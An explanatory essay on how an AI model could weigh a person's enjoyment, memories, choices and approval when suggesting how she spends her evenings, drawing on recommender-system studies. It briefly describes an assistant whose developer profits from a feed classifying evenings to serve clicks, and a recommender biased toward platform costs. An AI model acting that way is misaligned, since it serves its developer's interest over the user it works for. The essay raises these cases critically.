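Marta may also think that she ought to spend her evenings differently, whatever she enjoys, remembers enjoying or picks. *Wanting vs Liking*, an AI Alignment Forum index page by Nesov, Byrnes and Muehlhauser, lists a proposal by Nandi for teaching AI systems about such conflicts. The proposal adds approving to liking and wanting, where approving means what a person thinks she should do, given her goals and self-image.

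Liking, wanting and approving don't always go together. Someone on a diet may like and want chocolate without approving of it. Many people like their hobbies and approve of them but rarely get round to them. Liking corresponds to experienced utility, and wanting is a large part of decision utility. But approving isn't remembered utility, since someone could remember a trashy film with delight and still think they should have gone to bed. The proposal therefore adds approval as a target and leaves out remembered utility.

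Under this proposal, a system would judge liking from facial expressions, body language or questionnaires, infer wanting from choices, and ask people what they approve of. It would turn each into a score for every situation, put the scores on a common scale and combine them. One suggested formula, with each score running up to 100, is

combined score = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

Squaring the shortfalls penalises a very low score on one measure more than the same total shortfall spread across all three. An option that falls 60 points short on liking alone loses 3,600, while one that falls 20 points short on each measure loses 1,200. Another suggestion is to reject any option that fails on approval, whatever its other scores. Nandi's proposal reports no tests of these formulas and lists small questionnaire studies as a next step.

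Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a similar distinction in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 participants how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained models on the answers. Next, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and got a recommendation from the other ten. The recommendation matched their predicted actual preferences, matched their predicted ideal preferences, or was random. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had declined it.

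The table compares the two kinds of personal recommendation among the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The answers are on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

| | Matched to actual preferences | Matched to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
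| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Here people chose and enjoyed the same articles, but approved more of others. An assistant that balanced only choice, experience and memory could miss that conflict.

People who feel better off may be wrong, though. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. A reader can say the finance tips did her good without ever following one. The experiment also covers only one article per person, so it doesn't show whether people would stay with a service that served their ideals every day.

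### Adding the scores together

The simplest compromise is a weighted sum. The assistant could put Marta's three evenings on a common scale by using her average feeling during each one, its peak-end average and the number of nights in ten she picks it.

| Weights | Reading | Film | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| Choice counts double | 12 | 16.5 | 19.7 |
| Experience counts five times | 31 | 30.5 | 23.3 |

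Each evening scores highest under one set of weights, although nothing about Marta has changed. The choice of units also affects the result. With equal weights, if the assistant used her total feeling instead of her average, reading would beat the film by 36 to 34.5 only because totals are bigger numbers.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, had to put two quantities on a common scale to build a recommender that weighed each user's utility against a platform's costs. The size of the utility figures depended on the user's attitude to risk, so he rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1 before giving them equal weight. Rescaling stops one quantity from dominating just because its numbers happen to be larger, but it is not a way to decide how much lived enjoyment to give up for a better memory.

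The main trouble with a weighted sum of the three utilities is that the weights can't be derived from any measurement of Marta, so whoever sets them has already decided how to resolve the disagreement. A large enough gain on one measure can also make up for almost any loss on another. If choice has enough weight, a sufficiently compulsive feed will score highest however bad it feels to use.

### Setting a minimum for each

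Minimum standards prevent such trades. The assistant might suggest only evenings with a total of at least 20 and a peak-end average of at least 4, which rules out the feed. The book and the film both pass, so the assistant still needs another way to choose between them.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated a recommender that suggested only outings that met a minimum standard. The 250 simulated travellers lived in a grid-shaped city and went out after work to places such as restaurants, museums and parks. The benefit of each outing was the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. One version of the recommender required an outing to be likely enough to be worth the trip. Another required the traveller's expected regret, compared with the best alternative, to be low enough.

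| Recommender | Average benefit per outing | Outings not worth the trip | Suggestions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| At least 60% likely to be worth the trip | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Limited expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

Both standards more than doubled the average benefit, and the limit on regret closed just over half the gap between the ordinary recommender and the one with perfect knowledge. But the travellers were synthetic, and Uğurel and Yabe wrote the utility function that determined what was good for them, so nobody had to work out from a real person's behaviour whether she had enjoyed the museum. Both standards also protect a single kind of benefit, so the simulation doesn't test separate minimums for experience, memory and choice.

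It does show clearly what happens when the minimum is too high. If the recommender makes a suggestion with probability p, then

average benefit = p × (benefit of its suggestions) + (1 − p) × (benefit of people's own choices)

A stricter standard improves the suggestions but makes them rarer. When Uğurel and Yabe required a 90 percent chance that an outing would be worth the trip, the recommender made no suggestions.

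When the assistant suggests nothing, Marta usually scrolls her feed, and her evenings average a total of 19. If it makes a suggestion on half her nights and she gets 28 from each, her average rises to 23.5. If it waits for near-perfect evenings, makes one suggestion every ten nights and gets her 30, the average is only 20.1. That stricter standard is meant to protect her, but it would leave her with the feed, the worst evening for her, on most nights.

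A minimum total can also favor longer evenings. If the assistant requires a total of 25 and a peak-end average of 6, none of the original evenings qualifies. The film followed by music qualifies, with a total of 28 and an average of 6.5, but its total exceeds 25 only because it lasts seventy minutes.

### A different target for each kind of decision

The assistant could instead choose which utility to serve based on the situation. When Marta wants to relax after a hard day, it would serve her experience and suggest the book. On her birthday, it might serve her memory and suggest the film. For a choice of career, it might set both aside and help her make her own informed decision. The assistant then wouldn't have to weigh a pleasant hour against a fond memory every night.

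But someone has to sort the decisions into categories, and most evenings don't clearly belong to one. If Marta is tired on her birthday, there is a case for both the book and the film. An assistant whose developer profits from the feed could classify almost any evening as "entertainment" and choose based on her clicks. The rule therefore turns the disagreement into one about how to classify the evening, which Marta is less likely to notice.

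A company can also choose a target unintentionally through the wording of a survey. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) contrasts questionnaires about interests, which tend to capture long-term tastes, with those about values and those about satisfaction with the current video. A company that trains one model on answers about interests and another on answers about satisfaction has given them different targets, even if it calls both targets "user satisfaction".

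The case for varying the target by type of decision still rests mainly on argument. Khambatta and colleagues compared two targets for the same type of decision, which article to read, so their experiment can't show whether or when an assistant should switch between targets.

### Letting Marta set the target

Marta could make the value judgement herself, with a setting that tells the assistant to favour relaxing evenings, memorable ones or whatever she usually picks. Khambatta and colleagues recommend giving users more control of this kind. Such a setting also respects her autonomy better than a target that someone else chooses.

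Schleef's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people would use such a setting well. He had 284 people choose from lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One recommender ranked the lotteries by how well they suited the person's attitude to risk, and the other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. People used each recommender for ten rounds. Schleef estimates that the biased one led them to lotteries worth $0.57 less to them per round.

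Participants could then spend up to $1 to improve their chance of getting a particular recommender for the last ten rounds. They spent an average of 14 cents in favour of the better one, but the amount barely depended on how much it would benefit them. This weak link between payment and benefit is more worrying than the low average, which isn't a mistake in itself because at Schleef's prices the better recommender was never worth paying for in money alone.

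Schleef's participants knew the recommenders only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and had to infer what each did, whereas Marta would see a description such as "relaxing" or "memorable". So the experiment is better evidence against asking people to compare unlabelled recommenders than against letting them choose a target.

People might also choose better after trying the options. Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, tested this with a toolbar that suggested ways to highlight text in PowerPoint. They measured how much people valued each version using a standard method, in which a person compares a guaranteed option with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the option has a utility of 0.7.

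Thirteen people only imagined using the toolbars. Before each answer, another eight completed ten highlighting tasks with the certain option and ten with the mixture. The two groups gave significantly different utilities, and those who had used the toolbars tended to value the help more. But using the toolbars took two hours and tired people out, while imagining them took half an hour.

Hui and Boutilier then tried two shortcuts. The first, a training session followed by imagined comparisons, took half an hour, but people tended to value the help less than those who had only imagined it. They may have noticed the effort of reading the suggestions without using them long enough to appreciate the time saved. The second added five hands-on comparisons, which brought the total to an hour, and gave results closer to those of the full procedure. With eight or nine people in most groups, these differences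 are only suggestive, and Hui and Boutilier acknowledge they can't prove that the hands-on answers were more accurate.

A single trial of each evening could mislead Marta in the same way, especially if the book takes a few nights to become interesting. After a longer trial she would still choose from memory, and the film's ending might outweigh its boring first forty minutes. The assistant could show her the block-by-block ratings before she decides.

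Even then, her setting would be another choice, open to the same errors and impulses as her other choices. If she chose "relaxing" at breakfast and switched to "whatever I usually pick" at half past eleven at night, the assistant would face the same problem as with the late-night feed.

### Asking when the targets disagree

Nandi's proposal includes a more modest use of several measures, which is to treat a conflict between them as a sign that one may be wrong and ask the person. When Marta's feelings, memories and choices all favour the same evening, the assistant can just suggest it.

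People often know things that are worth asking them about. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the MovieLens data, in which people forecast their ratings of films they hadn't seen. For 551 of these forecasts, the same person rated the film at least a day later.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
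| The person | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |

Adding people's forecasts to all the information the recommenders had reduced the average squared error by 26 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person may know things the ratings don't record, such as that the trailer didn't interest her. But people's advantage over the trained recommenders in ranking their own films could have been due to chance, and the recommenders did at least as well as people on old films with many ratings. People also rated the films after watching them, so the results show that they can predict their later judgement of a film, but not whether they can predict how they will feel from moment to moment while watching it.

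But MovieLens users ignored almost all of these questions, so an assistant can't ask about everything. Suppose a question lowers Marta's enjoyment by one point, and switching from the feed to the book raises it by 14. Asking is worth the interruption if it changes her evening one time in five, for an average gain of 2.8 points, but not if it changes her evening one time in twenty, for an average gain of 0.7. This calculation uses total utility as the standard, so deciding when to ask also depends partly on which utility the assistant targets.

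Her answer may not resolve the conflict either, because it can depend on how the assistant words the question. She will probably say the feed if it asks what she feels like doing, but she may say the film if it asks which evening she will be glad of tomorrow. The assistant also still needs a default in case she doesn't answer.

It might be more useful to ask Marta about a new option, ten minutes of the feed followed by fifty minutes of reading. This would score 6, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, for a total of 31 and a peak-end average of 5.5, both higher than the book's. It also starts with what she usually picks. The plan works only if she is willing to stop after ten minutes and the book is still worth 5 to her after the feed. The assistant could suggest it at eight o'clock, before she opens the feed, and ask the next day how it went.
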